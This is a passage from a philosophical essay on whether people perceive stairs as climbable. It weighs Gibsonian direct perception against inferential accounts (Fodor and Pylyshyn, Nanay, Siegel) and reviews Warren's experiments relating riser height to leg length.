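Turvey and his colleagues also chose a climber as their main example, the marsh periwinkle, a snail that lives among plants on the shore. When the incoming tide touches the snail, it uses sight to head for the nearest stem and climbs out of the water's way. They proposed a law with two links. The first connects a pattern in the light with an ordinary visible property of the stem, which they guessed was being an upright, opaque surface of a certain minimum height and a limited width in the snail's view. The second connects this property with being climbable by a snail. If both links are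 lawful, the pattern in the light is lawfully connected with climbability, although only for this kind of animal on this kind of shore.

A law about steps could have the same form. For the person whose limit is 0.44 of their eye height, one link would connect the ratio of the angles in the light with the height of the step, and the other would connect that height with being climbable for that person. The first link follows from geometry, provided that the ground is level and the step stands on it. The second is weaker, because a step of the right height may be only a picture, or may give way.

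### Painted steps and rotten ones

Suppose someone paints a step on a vertical wall, with a riser 0.65 m high and a tread drawn in perspective above it. The painted edge really is 0.65 m above the ground, so for a person with an eye height of 1.6 m the formula gives 0.65/1.6, or about 0.41, and this value stays the same as they walk up to the wall. It is under their limit, so a visual system that relied on the ratio alone would class the wall as climbable, because the ratio doesn't depend on whether there is anything behind the edge to stand on.

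Favela and Chemero (2016), in *An Ecological Account of Visual "Illusions"*, describe a similar problem. A person faces a wall with a rectangle of another colour on it, which could be a picture or an opening onto a second wall further back. The person can tell which it is by swaying from side to side, because a picture moves together with the wall around it, while a wall behind an opening moves differently from the wall in front. Likewise, the back of a real tread shifts against its front edge as a person sways, and the back of a painted tread doesn't. So a richer pattern, spread over time, distinguishes real steps from painted ones, and anyone who can move can detect it.

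Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to this kind of answer. If a perceiver can use unlimited light, the claim that light specifies the world becomes trivial again, since the light from every page in every library may well specify almost everything. The claim should be tested against the light that actually caused a person to see something, and often that light isn't enough to specify what they saw. In a speech experiment they cite, listeners who were played the word "determine" with a cough in place of the *t* heard the whole word, with a cough in the background. The same cough in "escape" sounds like a *k* with a cough behind it. The sound at that moment did not fix what people heard, so something else must have contributed.

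Turvey and his colleagues replied that an animal in its natural surroundings can always look further, and that doing so is a normal part of how animals live. That is true, but people often don't look further. Someone who runs upstairs while talking over their shoulder may glimpse the first two steps and climb the other ten without looking. If their feet land correctly on those ten, the light did not guide them there. Gibsonians can appeal to the feel of the first steps and the rhythm of climbing, but this is close to saying that the person expects the rest of the staircase to be like the beginning. The objection stands for glimpses, although it doesn't apply to someone who stops and looks carefully.

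A rotten step is a harder case for Gibson than a painted one. If the rot is deep inside the wood, the step reflects the same light as a sound one, wherever the person stands and however they sway. Perhaps every low step in a certain building has held everyone who used it. This generalisation resembles the one about mammals born before 1982. It is true because of the carpenters and the building inspector, and it will stop being true if damp gets into the wood.

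Turvey and his colleagues would say that laws apply only where the right conditions exist. The laws of electron orbits do not operate in the core of the sun, where atoms have lost their electrons, but they are still laws. Turvey and his colleagues were also willing to call it a law that a rigid object with a sharp edge affords cutting. On this view, a law about steps could hold for human beings where stairs are well built.

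This reply works for sloping ground, because we can define level ground in advance and calculate the formula's error when the ground slopes. It doesn't work for rot, because the condition would have to be that steps are as strong as they look, and that would make the law trivially true. So a law connects light with the height of a step, and a moving person can also detect whether there is a surface to stand on, but Fodor and Pylyshyn are right about the strength of the wood. A person who presses on the board with one foot gets better information, since a weak board bends. Gibson never confined information to light, so he could count this as perceiving too, but most people don't test each step.

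### Knowing what the light goes with

Even a perfect law would not have satisfied Fodor and Pylyshyn. They read Gibson as using "information" to mean correlation, so that light contains information about a staircase because features of the light correlate with features of the staircase. They objected that, by this definition, the staircase contains just as much information about the light. Yet people learn about the staircase from the light and not the reverse, because they have receptors for light but not for staircases.

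People see stairs when a hologram reproduces the light from a staircase, and they see nothing when the lamp is switched off at night, although the stairs are still there. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded from such cases that the visual system detects only properties of the light. The ratio of two angles can affect a detector, but the fact that this ratio goes with low steps cannot, because a correlation between kinds of things cannot strike an eye. A person who detects the ratio therefore learns about the step only if they also know, in some form, that the two go together and use this knowledge as a premise.

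Turvey and his colleagues answered with a balance that tips only when the object on it weighs four ounces or more. Like the kitchen scale, it works because of its construction and the law of gravity, without any knowledge of weight. They argued similarly about sharks. A flatfish hiding in the sand produces a weak electric field that pulses as the fish breathes, and a shark swimming above will dig for the fish. On their account, detecting a field of this type and taking something to be food are the same state of the shark under two descriptions, so the shark does not have to infer one from the other.

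Turvey and his colleagues also thought that perception is for adjusting activity to surroundings. They believed their critics, Fodor and Pylyshyn, were wrong to treat it as forming beliefs, such as the belief that this is the Lone Ranger. Someone writing a letter keeps their head, back and arm in the right relation to the desk for an hour while thinking only about the words. They perceive the desk all that time, but it would be strange to say that they keep reaching conclusions about it.

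This is a good reply as far as the control of movement goes. Something has to connect the pattern in the light with what the animal does, but it need not be a premise. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that inference was literally the only proposal in the field, but that remark about psychology in 1981 doesn't show that nothing else could make the connection. They allowed for "compiled" detectors, which get from light to surfaces by a fixed routine that the perceiver's beliefs and wishes cannot alter, though they still called such routines inferential. If the word covers any process that starts with one thing and reliably ends with another, then a car's warning light infers that the fuel is low, and Gibson had no reason to object to inference of that kind.

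The reply is much weaker when perception leads to a belief. A person who looks at a high step and says "I'll need the ladder" has combined what they saw with what they know about the ladder, something a balance never does. Turvey and his colleagues wanted to keep belief formation separate from perception and left it for later, so they did not explain how a state that is only an adjustment of activity becomes a reason to fetch a ladder. They also said little about what happens inside the perceiver. Fodor and Pylyshyn had called Gibson's talk of resonance "whistling in the dark", and the vision scientist Shimon Ullman was asking at the same time what mechanism was supposed to pick up the information.

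Fodor and Pylyshyn offered a test for some of these cases. If what a person expects or wants can change a response in arbitrary ways, the response isn't simple detection. A hologram of a staircase would be a good way to apply the test. If people still see something climbable after they learn that it is a hologram, their perception seems to be a fixed routine, even though they won't try to climb it. But a fixed routine may still contain intermediate steps, as the compiled detectors do, so passing the test would not show that perception is direct.

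### Seeing the Pole Star

A person can look straight at something without knowing what it is. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a sailor, Smith, who is lost on a foggy evening and sees the Pole Star when the sky clears. If he sees it as the Pole Star, he knows which way is north and makes for port. If he takes it for a firefly, or just some star, he is still lost. The star is the same in each case, so what Smith does next depends on what he takes it to be. The standard theory explains this by saying that he represents the star differently in each case.

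Gibson could not appeal to representations to explain how Smith can see a star as the Morning Star but not as the Evening Star. According to his critics, he tried instead to explain this by giving the star several properties, of which Smith picks up one. They argued that this cannot work if specification is correlation. The Morning Star and the Evening Star are both the planet Venus, so whatever correlates with one correlates with the other, and no pattern in the light could specify being the Morning Star without also specifying being the Evening Star.

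Turvey and his colleagues took their answer from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that laws relate properties rather than describing all the members of a class. It is a law that diamonds have a refractive index of 2.419. Suppose miners find only diamonds in a rock called kimberlite. Then everything they find there has that refractive index, but this is not a law. So light can be lawfully connected with one property of a thing but not with all its other properties. For a marsh periwinkle, a plant stem is both an obstacle and something to climb. Turvey and his colleagues suggest that each property has its own pattern in the light, and that contact with the tide makes the snail respond to the pattern for climbing. Likewise, a bottle is something to throw during a bar fight and something to put a cigarette out in at other times.

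This is a plausible account of the snail. It also fits a staircase that is an obstacle to a man with a pram and a way up for a man with empty hands. But it doesn't explain Smith's case. Suppose two sailors are in the same boat, equally lost and equally keen to get home, but only one has studied astronomy. The occasion is the same for both, yet only he turns the boat round, because of something he has learned about stars. Similarly, if a caretaker has told only one of two visitors to a building that the third step of a staircase is rotten, only that visitor will step over it. Gibsonians can say that the visitors perceive the same step and differ only in what they believe. That may be right, but then perceiving affordances explains less of what people do on stairs than Gibson hoped, and Gibsonians have not answered the objection about seeing-as for any case that depends on knowledge.

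### Glass doors, sharks and bent sticks

Gibson's own example of a misperceived affordance is a man who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway, walks into it and hurts himself. As he approached, the edges of the doorway spread apart in his view as those of an open doorway would, so he steered well. A little dust on the glass would have prevented the accident. (In the "visual cliff", glass causes the opposite confusion, because it is strong enough to stand on but covers an apparent drop.) Gibson explained such errors by saying that people misperceive when they pick up misinformation.

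It is hard to see what misinformation could be on Gibson's theory. When someone mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway, any pattern that occurs only with open doorways must be absent. If the pattern can also occur with a closed glass door, it never specified an open doorway. Greif (2019), in *Affording Illusions?*, notes that Gibson saw the problem of how we get things wrong but did not conclusively solve it.

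Fodor and Pylyshyn pose a dilemma. Either a person can directly perceive that a plant is edible when it isn't, or they can't. If they can, Gibson must explain the error. If they can't, the person who eats a poisonous plant was doing something other than directly perceiving, and Gibson must explain what that was. Saying that the person failed to pick up enough information isn't an adequate answer, because a bird flies into a window that we may see from the same light. The standard explanation is that we know more about windows than birds do. This is a fair point about the bird, but it doesn't seem to explain the error of the man in Gibson's example, who presumably knew about glass doors.

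Turvey and his colleagues replied that perception can't be wrong at all. Kalmijn had buried two electrodes in sand and passed a current between them that copied the electric field of a flatfish. Sharks dug there as persistently as they dig for fish. Turvey and his colleagues held that the sharks made no mistake, because in a shark's niche a law links that kind of field to food, and that swimming on would have been the mistake. They said the same of a climbing vine, *Monstera gigantea*, whose seedlings grow towards the darkest part of the horizon, which is usually the nearest climbable tree. If someone puts a dark box nearby, the seedlings grow into it and get too little light to thrive.

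The reply shows only that digging was a sensible response to that field, since a shark that ignored such fields would starve. But there was no fish, and the shark gave up and left when it found none, so the dig failed even for the shark. Nobody thinks seedlings have beliefs, so we lose nothing by refusing to call one mistaken. The man who walked into the glass door, though, will say he was wrong, because he thought the doorway was open. If his perception was neither right nor wrong, the mistake must lie in a belief he got from it, and the reply doesn't explain how he got it. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already called an earlier version of this move, by Turvey and Shaw, "suicidal".

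Favela and Chemero defend the same position at greater length. They want to drop the words "veridical" and "illusory", since a set of stairs either affords climbing to a given animal or doesn't, and on their view there is no inner picture of the stairs that could be true or false. In fog, the light doesn't contain enough information about a distant building. A short-sighted animal has the information available but picks it up badly. A straight stick half under water looks bent to every person with healthy eyes, because our eyes evolved for seeing in air. Gannets, which dive for fish, have eyes that compensate for the bending of light at the surface, so the stick would not look bent to them. Errors persist, they argue, only when the animal cannot explore or doesn't explore enough. Anyone who lifts the stick out of the water can see that it is straight.

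Gibsonians are right that illusions are regular and that most of them disappear when people can move about. But those who think perception requires inference also expect illusions to be regular, since the same premises would lead to the same wrong conclusion every time. Exploration can also come too late, as when someone discovers that a step is rotten by falling through it.

Greif separates perceptual illusions from the misperception of affordances, which he thinks Gibson conflated. Drawing on work by the neuroscientist Dale Purves and his colleagues, he argues that some illusions help an animal to perceive an affordance correctly. For example, suppose that every step looked a tenth higher than it was, and that a person's stepping had become calibrated to how steps look. The person would be under an illusion about height but would never misjudge which steps they could climb. With the rotten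 step, by contrast, the person sees its height and shape correctly and is wrong only about whether it can be climbed. The bent stick is therefore not much help to Gibson's defenders, because explaining how things look in water does not explain how someone can see everything on the surface of a step correctly and still trust it with their weight.

### Where the premises come from

Turvey and his colleagues objected in turn that to infer from the light that a step is climbable, a perceiver needs a premise about the light, the hypothesis that the step is climbable, and some inner vocabulary in which to frame that hypothesis. If the perceiver got the hypothesis by inference, that earlier inference needed hypotheses too, and so on without end. If a physical process supplied it, then physical processes can connect an animal with climbability without inference, as Gibson said. Turvey and his colleagues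 described inference theories as taking out a loan of intelligence that science could never repay.

Turvey and his colleagues' best example is the gannet's dive. The bird must fold its wings just before it hits the water, because its light, hollow bones will break if it folds them too late. If it folds them because it represents what will happen otherwise, we need to explain where it got that knowledge. It can't have learned it by crashing, because the crash would have killed it. Turvey and his colleagues preferred the psychologist David Lee's explanation. As the bird falls, the texture of the water expands in its view, and the size of any patch divided by the rate at which it is growing gives the time left until contact. If a patch is growing by a tenth of its size per second, a bird moving at a steady speed will reach it in ten seconds. On this account, the bird need only fold its wings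 when this quantity falls to a certain value.

That account neatly explains what the gannet uses, but natural selection weakens the complaint about origins. Birds that fold their wings in time have chicks that inherit the timing, so no bird has to discover it. Inference theorists can call what the chicks inherit a premise, and Gibsonians can call it a well-adjusted reflex, without either side assuming any unexplained intelligence.

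The complaint about vocabulary was harder to answer at the time. Computer programs of the 1970s could recognise arrangements of blocks, but only because programmers had chosen descriptions that suited blocks. Turvey and his colleagues pointed out that nobody had explained how a perceiver arrives at the right description before knowing what it is looking at, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had no explanation either. Neural networks have since learned useful visual features from examples, without programmers choosing the features. The complaint was fair against the theories of 1981, but it is no longer a good reason to think perception by inference is impossible.

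## The argument that we see things as climbable

Nanay rejects Gibson's account of pickup but agrees with him that we see climbability instead of working it out. He argues that to do something to an object, a person must represent it as something they can do that to, and that this representation is part of perception, not a belief that perception gives rise to. This argument does not depend on which patterns the light contains.

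Nanay uses "Q-able" as a general term for properties such as being climbable, catchable or edible, where Q is any goal-directed action. An object is Q-able for someone, at a given time and in given circumstances, if and only if their attempt to Q it succeeds in enough of the relatively close possible worlds. Possible worlds are ways things could be, and the close ones differ little from the way things are. Nanay requires more than consistency with the laws of nature, because no law stops a person from climbing a vertical wall of polished marble without equipment, yet we wouldn't call the wall climbable. How many successes are enough depends on the context. We sometimes call a slope skiable when someone has only a slight chance of getting down it, and at other times only when they have a good chance.

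The definition gives sensible results for stairs. The library stairs stop being climbable for the woman when she breaks her leg. A rotten step isn't climbable, even if it looks sound, because the rot is part of the circumstances. Someone who trusts the step wrongly represents it as climbable, so Nanay has a simple account of the errors that Gibson struggled to explain. A person can represent a step as climbable without having the concept of a possible world, just as a person can tell parabolas from other curves without knowing the definition of a parabola.

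### Reaching for a cup

If a neuroscientist made someone's arm go up by stimulating their brain, the person would not have raised it. Nanay infers that a mental state makes the difference between an action and a mere movement, and he tries to stay neutral about which state it is. His main example is what the philosopher Kent Bach called an executive representation, an often unconscious state that represents where a person's limbs are and where they are going. It represents a limb's next position as something the person will bring about, not as a forecast.

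On Nanay's account, someone reaching for a cup of coffee must represent their hand arriving at the cup as a result of what they are about to do. He thinks they could not do this without representing the cup as reachable. He says the same about every goal-directed action, so anyone who starts to climb a step represents it as climbable, whether or not they get to the top.

Nanay considers two apparent counterexamples. In the first, James Bond tries to defuse a bomb with hundreds of wires and has no idea whether he can. Nanay replies that Bond thinks success very unlikely but not impossible, and so represents the bomb as defusable in the minimal sense. In the second, someone threatens to kill a man unless he jumps across San Francisco Bay, and the man jumps, knowing that he can't get across. Nanay replies that the man is only *trying* to jump across, and that the man rightly thinks trying is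 possible.

A Gibsonian will reject the premise that action needs a representation of its goal. Nanay thinks that we cannot explain why a predator moves in a certain direction without saying that it represents its prey as being there. But Turvey and his colleagues had explained both the shark's digging and the snail's climbing without appealing to representation. Someone who finds their explanations adequate has no reason to accept Nanay's premise.

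Nanay (2013), in *Between Perception and Action*, makes the premise safer by weakening it. He uses the term "pragmatic representation" for the representational component of whatever mental state immediately precedes an action, which makes it "true by definition" that every action requires one. But a definition cannot show that such a component exists, and Nanay supports its existence mainly by doubting that we can explain much about the mind without representations. Jackson (2015), reviewing the essay collection *Does Perception Have Content?*, describes a more specific argument of Nanay's. People who are shown one flash while hearing two beeps see two flashes, and Nanay thinks the brain must be matching a representation from hearing with one from vision. This is a reasonable challenge to Gibsonians, but even if they could not answer it, it would show only that perception represents some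 things, not that it represents steps as climbable.

Another gap in the argument appears when we apply one of Nanay's own principles. He points out that people who reach for a tomato don't need to represent it as something that won't vanish at their touch. They may take this for granted, because failing to represent a thing as having some property is different from representing it as lacking that property. By the same reasoning, a person who reaches for a cup might simply fail to represent it as out of reach, without representing it as reachable, and Bond might simply fail to represent the bomb as impossible to defuse. Nanay could answer that planning a movement that ends at the cup already amounts to representing the cup as reachable. That is plausible, but it places the representation in the plan for the movement, and a plan is not obviously a way of seeing the cup.

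### The ball behind the plexiglass

Even if Nanay is right that people represent things as climbable, catchable and so on, they might do so only in belief, which is his shorthand here for any representation that isn't perceptual. For example, someone sees that a tomato is red and round, knows that red, round things like this are good to eat, and comes to believe that they can eat it. Nanay observes that a belief of this kind has to depend on the person's other beliefs, since someone who thought the tomato was behind glass would not form it.

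Nanay then describes a person who knows they are standing behind a strong sheet of plexiglass. Someone on the other side throws a beach ball at them, and they reach out to catch it. They are performing the action of catching, though without success, so by the earlier argument they represent the ball as catchable. But they know that they can't catch it. If the representation came from a belief about the situation, their knowledge of the plexiglass should have prevented it. He concludes that the representation is perceptual, like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to a person who has measured them.

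One could object that the reach is only a reflex, in which case the person isn't performing an action and Nanay's argument does not apply. He gives three reasons for thinking that it isn't one:

- The person can keep still if they really want to, whereas nobody can stop their knee from jerking when a doctor taps it.
- The movement doesn't surprise them, as a reflex tends to.
- They would reach differently if they took the ball to be higher, lower or a tennis ball, but the knee jerks in the same way however the patient represents the hammer.

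In a footnote, Nanay compares the case with Charles Darwin's reaction to a puff adder. Darwin put his face close to the thick glass in front of the snake, determined not to flinch, but when it struck he jumped back a yard or two. He wrote that "my resolution went for nothing". By Nanay's own tests, this looks more like a reflex than the catch does, because Darwin could not keep still and his speed astonished him. The example shows how little a movement may depend on belief, but it is the wrong kind of movement for the argument.

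Even if the catch isn't a reflex, it could be a habit. A person who has caught hundreds of balls can suppress the habit, isn't surprised by the catch, and adjusts it to the size and height of the ball, so none of Nanay's reasons counts against this. He can reply that a habitual catch is still an action and so needs a representation of the ball as catchable. His argument then depends entirely on the claim that action requires such a representation, which a Gibsonian denies.

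Nanay's reply about San Francisco Bay also creates a problem for this argument. If a man who knows that he cannot jump across the Bay is only trying to jump across it, then a person who knows that they cannot catch the ball is presumably only trying to catch it. They need only represent the ball as something they can try to catch, which is consistent with what they know about the plexiglass. Nanay might say that the cases differ because the jumper decides to make a hopeless attempt, while the catcher reaches out before thinking. But if the catcher hasn't yet thought about the plexiglass, their knowledge of it may have come too late to stop them.

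This suggests another explanation, on which the representation is not perceptual but is quick and crude. It includes the ball's path and speed but leaves out the plexiglass because there isn't time to consider it. Nanay's argument against belief assumes that a non-perceptual state would have to take account of such things, but a person who knows that flying is safe may still be afraid of it. The philosopher Tamar Gendler has proposed the term "alief" for automatic states that can conflict with belief in this way. Orlandi, in a review also titled *Between Perception and Action*, notes that Nanay argues that these states are perceptual without saying what distinguishes perceptual states from non-perceptual ones, and wonders how Nanay's pragmatic representations differ from unconscious beliefs that people acquire through the senses.

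The two cases should differ in how long they last. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after an hour, but a person behind plexiglass would probably stop reaching by the tenth ball. Nanay concedes that seeing that something is Q-able may be easier to unlearn than the illusion, though he denies that this affects his argument. But once the person stops reaching, the only reason he gave for thinking that they represent the ball as catchable is gone.

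This problem is worse for stairs. A staircase stands still, so people who know it is behind plexiglass have plenty of time to remember that, and nobody lifts a foot to climb it. The case of the ball therefore has no direct counterpart for climbing. If what holds for catching also holds for climbing, the case could show at most that a person who is already climbing a step perceptually represents it as climbable. Nanay claims only that, for some actions, we sometimes see things as Q-able. He excludes complex actions, since nobody sees that a war is winnable. He also allows that the limit may vary with skill. An expert at bridge might literally see that a hand is worth a bid of two clubs, while a beginner has to count points.

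In the 2013 book, Nanay's examples of what perception represents are an object's size relative to one's grip, its weight relative to one's capacity to lift it, and its location relative to oneself. Orlandi asks how weight for lifting differs from liftability. The difference matters at least for steps, because a rotten step can be the right height for the legs and still not be climbable. If perception represents only that relative height, the person needs something else to get from it to "climbable", and that may well be a belief.

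### What survives without representation

In *Do We See Apples as Edible?*, Nanay (2011) says that his argument can be restated for philosophers who think that perception represents nothing and instead relates us directly to things and their properties. He explains that they can still ask which properties perception is sensitive to. The restated conclusion would be that a person's perception is sensitive to a step's climbability, whatever they believe about the step. This is very close to Gibson's claim, so it should appeal to his followers.

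But the argument depends on an error, and errors are hard to restate without representation. Nobody can catch the ball behind the plexiglass, so it has no catchability for the person to be sensitive to. Philosophers who reject representation might say that the person is sensitive to something the ball does have, such as a path that passes within arm's length. That would explain why the person reaches, but the explanation would no longer involve catchability. Without representational content, then, Nanay's example no longer supports the claim that people see what they can do with a thing. The remaining claim is that to climb a step successfully, a person must in some way be sensitive to the fact that they can climb it, and both Gibson and his critics could accept that.

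### A tree for two sisters

The plexiglass argument covers both conscious and unconscious perception. *Do We See Apples as Edible?* is about conscious experience, and in it Nanay bases his argument on a revised version of one by Susanna Siegel, a philosopher at Harvard. Siegel argued that a pine tree looks different to someone who has learned to recognise pines, and that the difference lies in experiencing the tree as a pine. Nanay objects that the difference could arise because people who have learned about pines attend to different things, such as the shape of the cones and the way the needles are bundled.

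Nanay replaces the pine with a tree that someone experiences first as climbable for herself and then as climbable for her twin sister, who is equally tall and climbs equally well. She attends to the same features each time, including the height of the lowest branches and the texture of the bark. If the two experiences differ, attention cannot explain why. Nanay concludes that they must present different properties, being climbable for her and being climbable for her sister.

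As Nanay admits, this alone shows only that we consciously see things as climbable if the two experiences differ, if the difference is perceptual, and if every such perceptual difference is a difference in the properties presented. Few people would deny that a bouncing basketball feels different when it is yours to catch, but it is much less clear that it *looks* different. Nanay doubts that we could settle this by introspection, so he turns to patients who have lost awareness of one side of space after brain damage. He also considers whether a woman who sees the tree as climbable for herself imagines climbing it, and answers that this would leave open whether the imagined action is part of her perceptual experience. That is true, but the whole difference could also be in how her arms and legs feel.

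### Being able to and being drawn to

So far the question has been whether people see what they *can* do. Siegel's *Affordances and the Contents of Perception* (2014) discusses cases where a thing seems to call for an action, which she calls experienced mandates. These cases are closer to Koffka's postbox than to Gibson's.

According to Jackson, philosophers had mostly used affordances as evidence that perception has no content. Whether someone sees the ocean as inviting a swim depends on the person and the situation, and many theorists thought the content of a representation could not depend on context in that way. Siegel argues that nothing about affordances prevents experience from representing them.

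Mitchell (2021), in *Experiencing Mandates*, gives the example of a dessert trolley on which all the desserts look edible, a few look inviting, and the chocolate éclairs seem to demand that he eat them. Climbable things can vary in the same way. An office worker who passes a low wall every morning may see that they could climb it but feel no pull to do so, while a child on the same pavement can hardly resist climbing it. *Understanding phenomenological differences in how affordances solicit action* traces such differences to the person's concerns in the situation. It also distinguishes how strong the pull is from whether it is pleasant and how far it feels like one's own.

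Siegel tries to capture the pull entirely in terms of content. On Mitchell's account of her view, when music makes someone want to dance, their experience has a nested content, roughly "it is answered that the music is to be danced to". If the music invites dancing but leaves the listener unmoved, the experience has only the inner part. Mitchell objects with the example of a football match. A spectator watches a player run towards the ball in front of an open goal, and sees the ball as to be kicked and the player as answering. The player's experience could have the same content, but only the player feels that they themselves must kick the ball. Adding "by me" to the content would fix this, but Mitchell thinks it would require a capacity for self-representation that infants and animals probably lack.

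Mitchell proposes that the thing looks as if it is *to be* acted on, and that the demand is the feeling of one's body getting ready to act. Philosophers such as Erik Rietveld, who deny that perception has content, think that the bodily readiness is enough and that there is no need to add content. Mitchell answers with the example of a person recovering from food poisoning who finds the chocolate bars in a supermarket inviting but has no inclination to eat one. If that is possible, an invitation can't simply be readiness to act. The example is not decisive, because the person may just remember how inviting chocolate usually is.

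This distinction between being able to act and being drawn to act matters most for the plexiglass case. Nanay's claim is about what people can do with a thing, but reaching for the ball seems to be better evidence of a demand, since the person is drawn to reach even though they know they cannot catch it. We can describe this as the body getting ready to catch, without supposing that anything in the person represents the catch as possible.

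### The view that we only believe it

Some philosophers think that climbability never appears in visual experience. In *Rich or Thin?*, Siegel and Byrne (2015) debate the more general question of which properties do. On the Thin View, which Alex Byrne defends, visual experience presents only a short list of properties such as colour, shape and position. Siegel defends the Rich View, on which it presents much more. Her examples include a man in a lift who tenses and clutches his belongings when the doors open and he sees you. His discomfort seems as plain as the colour of his coat, but a defender of the Thin View will say that you see his posture and judge that he is uncomfortable. According to Jackson, Mohan Matthen similarly thinks that someone looking at a gap in the floorboards sees the edges and judges that there is nothing between them. By that reasoning, we would judge, not see, that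 a stair is missing.

In *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds* (2024), Hansen accepts that experience is richer than the Thin View allows but disagrees with Siegel about how. Siegel thinks we sometimes see a thing as belonging to a kind, as with the pine. Hansen argues that the better explanation is that we see what the thing affords when we engage with it. This avoids some difficulties about kinds that look exactly alike. But affordances can raise a similar difficulty, because a sound step and a rotten one can look exactly alike even though only the sound one is climbable.

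The Thin View easily explains the case of the two people whose eyes are equally high but whose legs differ, so that only one of them can climb a given step. On this view, the step looks the same to both, but they have learned to believe different things about it. A defender of the Rich View can answer that calibration changes how a step looks as well as what people conclude from it.

It is hard to find a case that would settle this. One example is the visitor whom the caretaker has warned about the third step. On the Thin View, the step looks as low and flat as it did before, and only the visitor's belief has changed. On Nanay's view, the step may also look as it did before, namely climbable, because the warning does not affect perception. The visitor steps over it on either view. William Lycan, whose essay Jackson reviews, doubts that there is a clear line between perception and cognition,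 and finds it hard to see what could establish what vision represents.

A lasting change in the body might be more informative than a remark from a caretaker. If the woman with the broken leg never recovers, the Rich View allows that the library stairs will eventually look different to her, even though their height looks the same. On the Thin View, only her beliefs will change. But asking her whether she can climb the stairs would not be enough to decide between the two views, because she would give the same answer whether she saw that she couldn't or only believed it.

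## Experiments on which stairs people judge climbable

Warren (1984), in *Perceiving affordances*, reported three experiments in which he varied the height of a stair's riser relative to people's leg length. Psychologists can measure how well people's answers about whether they can climb a step fit the length of their legs, but the answers don't show whether people saw that the step was climbable or only believed it.

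Gibson had written that affordances must be measured relative to the animal. Warren did this by dividing riser height by leg length, which gives a ratio without units. He later compared such ratios with the Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict when a smooth flow will become turbulent in systems of very different sizes. He expected the stair ratio to have a critical value, at which a person could no longer walk up and would have to use their hands or knees, and an optimal value, at which climbing would take the least energy. If people of different sizes have the same proportions, both values should be the same for everyone, and Warren thought that people's judgements and preferences would follow them.

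### The highest step

Warren asked a short group and a tall group of participants to judge whether they could climb steps of different heights. He defined the limit as the height they judged climbable half the time. The tall group accepted higher steps than the short group. But when he divided the limits by leg length, the groups no longer differed significantly, according to *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*. Both groups accepted steps up to about 0.88 times their leg length.

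Suppose that Ines has legs 75 cm long and Tom has legs 90 cm long. With a limit of 0.88 of leg length, Ines's limit is 66 cm and Tom's is 79 cm. A 72 cm step is 0.96 of Ines's leg length and 0.80 of Tom's, so she should judge it unclimbable and he should judge it climbable. The equivalent step for Tom would be 86 cm high, which is 0.96 of his leg length.

Warren also had a biomechanical model, which predicts the highest step from the lengths of the parts of the leg. If *L* is the length of the whole leg, *U* the upper leg and *S* the lower leg, the highest step is

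*R* = *L* + *U* − *S*.

The formula describes the moment when the foot lands on the step. The standing leg is straight, so the hip is *L* above the floor. The other leg is bent as tightly as possible, with the knee pointing at the ceiling and the shin folded back against the thigh. The knee is *U* above the hip and the foot is *S* below the knee, so the foot is *L* + *U* − *S* above the floor. If the upper and lower leg together make up the whole leg, then *L* = *U* + *S* and the formula reduces to *R* = 2*U*. The highest step is then twice the length of the upper leg, so a limit of 0.88 of leg length means that the upper leg is 0.44 of leg length.

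So 0.88 can't be exactly right for everybody. Someone whose upper leg is 0.46 of their leg length should be able to climb a step 0.92 times their leg length. The single ratio works to the extent that short and tall people have legs with the same proportions.

The ratio of 0.88 also depends on how one measures a leg. Thompson (1999) explains in *Climbability*, a university teaching page, that Warren subtracted each person's sitting height from their standing height. (The page wrongly says that people judged which surfaces they could sit on. Warren's subtitle is "Visual guidance of stair climbing".) Measuring from the floor to the hip joint would give a longer leg, because the joint is above the surface a person sits on. If the difference were 8 cm, Ines's leg would be 83 cm long, and 0.88 of that is 73 cm, a step that she should judge too high by Warren's measure.

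Two things weaken Warren's result a little. *Perception of Affordance during Short-Term Exposure to Weightlessness in Parabolic Flight* (Bourrelly, McIntyre and colleagues, 2016) notes that Warren compared people's judgements with a climbing ability he computed from his model of the folded leg. We therefore don't know whether people could have climbed the steps they accepted. The experiment could also have missed a small difference that remained between the two groups after the heights were divided by leg length. Still, the groups clearly differed in centimetres and no longer differed significantly after the division, as Warren had predicted.

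### The cheapest step

Warren also measured the energy people spent climbing. In an email that a Cardiff researcher collected in *Thanks to all who replied to my query regarding stairs* (1997), he explained that he had used a "stairmill" built for research by the US government. A stairmill is a moving staircase that a person climbs without getting any higher, so an experimenter can study a long climb in a small room.

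Lifting a 70 kg person by one metre takes about 690 joules of work against gravity, however high the steps are. But people use more energy than this, and the extra depends on the riser. With very low risers, they swing their legs many times for each metre they gain, and with very high ones, they push up from a deeply bent knee. The riser that takes the least energy is in between, and the figure usually given from Warren's measurements is 0.26 of leg length. That is 19.5 cm for Ines and 23.4 cm for Tom. When people chose by eye which stairs they would prefer to climb, their choice matched the riser height that took the least energy.

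Habit can't easily explain why short and tall people preferred different risers. Both groups mostly use the same public stairs, whose risers are often about 17 or 18 cm, so if they preferred what they were used to, they should have picked the same riser. The idea that people work out their preference from facts they know about themselves also has some trouble, because hardly anyone knows how much energy they use per metre of stairs. But someone who remembers which climbs left them out of breath, and has noticed that low steps are fiddly and high ones tiring, might choose well without any pickup of information in Gibson's sense.

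People hardly ever walk up steps of 66 or 79 cm, so it isn't obvious when they would have learned how high a step they can climb. Followers of Gibson who appeal to calibration and opponents who appeal to knowledge both need some experience that could have calibrated perception or supplied that knowledge. Clambering onto walls, tables and rocks as a child might have provided that experience.

### Stiff hips and weak legs

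Warren's model is based on the lengths of bones and assumes that the hip and knee will fold completely and that the muscles can then lift the body. These assumptions are doubtful for older adults. In 1992, Konczak, Meeuwsen and Cress studied how young and older adults perceive the highest step they can climb. Leg length alone did not account for the older adults' limits, and the experimenters also had to consider leg strength and flexibility. According to Thompson, they concluded, as Meeuwsen had in an earlier study, that ageing adults judge steps both by a measure based on their own body and by how strong and flexible they think they are.

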